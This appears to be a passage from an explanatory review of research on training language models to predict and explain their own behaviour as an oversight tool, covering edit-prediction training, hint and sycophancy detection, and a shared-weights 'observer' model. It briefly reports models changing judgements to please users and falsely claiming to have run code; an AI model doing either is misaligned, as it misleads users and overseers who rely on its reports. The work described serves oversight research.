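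In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B described a short program that picks a random number, and misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The old names had caused most of the mistakes. A human would have had little reason to plant this cue. An attribution could have highlighted the names without showing that renaming them would correct the mistake.

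The training questions ask whether a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The answer is yes if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and no if it moved by 15 or less. The "no" examples are harder than random edits because the agent had considered each one promising enough to try. The labels come from measured rates, so they don't depend on the agent's interpretation, though they do depend on its choice of edits. Karvonen and colleagues say that their explanations concern behaviour and not internal computation.

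They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 37,000 and 40,000 of these questions, respectively. Both improved substantially on new cases, including some from a different source of prompts, and ended up about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that was only given the conversation and the proposed edit.

The training also helped with planted hints, which it hadn't targeted. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time it was asked whether removing a hint would change its answer. After training, when a user's opinion had changed its judgement of a Reddit story, it said so 82% of the time, with 9% false alarms. For exam hints, the figures were 83% and 53%, so it still answered yes about many hints that hadn't affected its answer. The larger model had almost no false alarms but recognised only 11% of the influential opinions and 45% of the influential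 exam hints.

A user learns more from an open question, such as "Why did you do that?", because the answer might name a cause she hadn't considered. Karvonen and colleagues also trained on the agent's written explanations to teach models to answer such questions, with mixed results. The larger model's accuracy at attributing its answers to hints rose from 0.59 to 0.68, while the smaller model didn't improve. On other behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

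The broader data also cast doubt on privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical questions about each model, and neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Li and colleagues had found a gap of 25 percentage points for hints with the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ, but they suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that on a varied task a model needs more data to learn its general tendencies before any inside information becomes useful.

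*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports an advantage on a broader set of tests, which include recognising when a model changed a moral judgement to please a user and when it falsely claimed to have run code. The paper adds a separate role, the observer, to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the model's weights and answers questions about what the model did or would do, including after an edit to the prompt. Regular training steps pull the model's ordinary answers back towards the original ones, serving the same purpose as the behavioural regulariser.

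The observer's average AUROC was 0.907. Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen scored 0.684 and 0.647, which *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* treats as evidence that sharing weights helps. But a more capable model scored 0.828 just by reading the conversations, without this training. The two larger models may therefore have done badly for reasons other than not sharing Qwen's weights, and the gap of more than 0.2 probably overstates how much sharing them helps.
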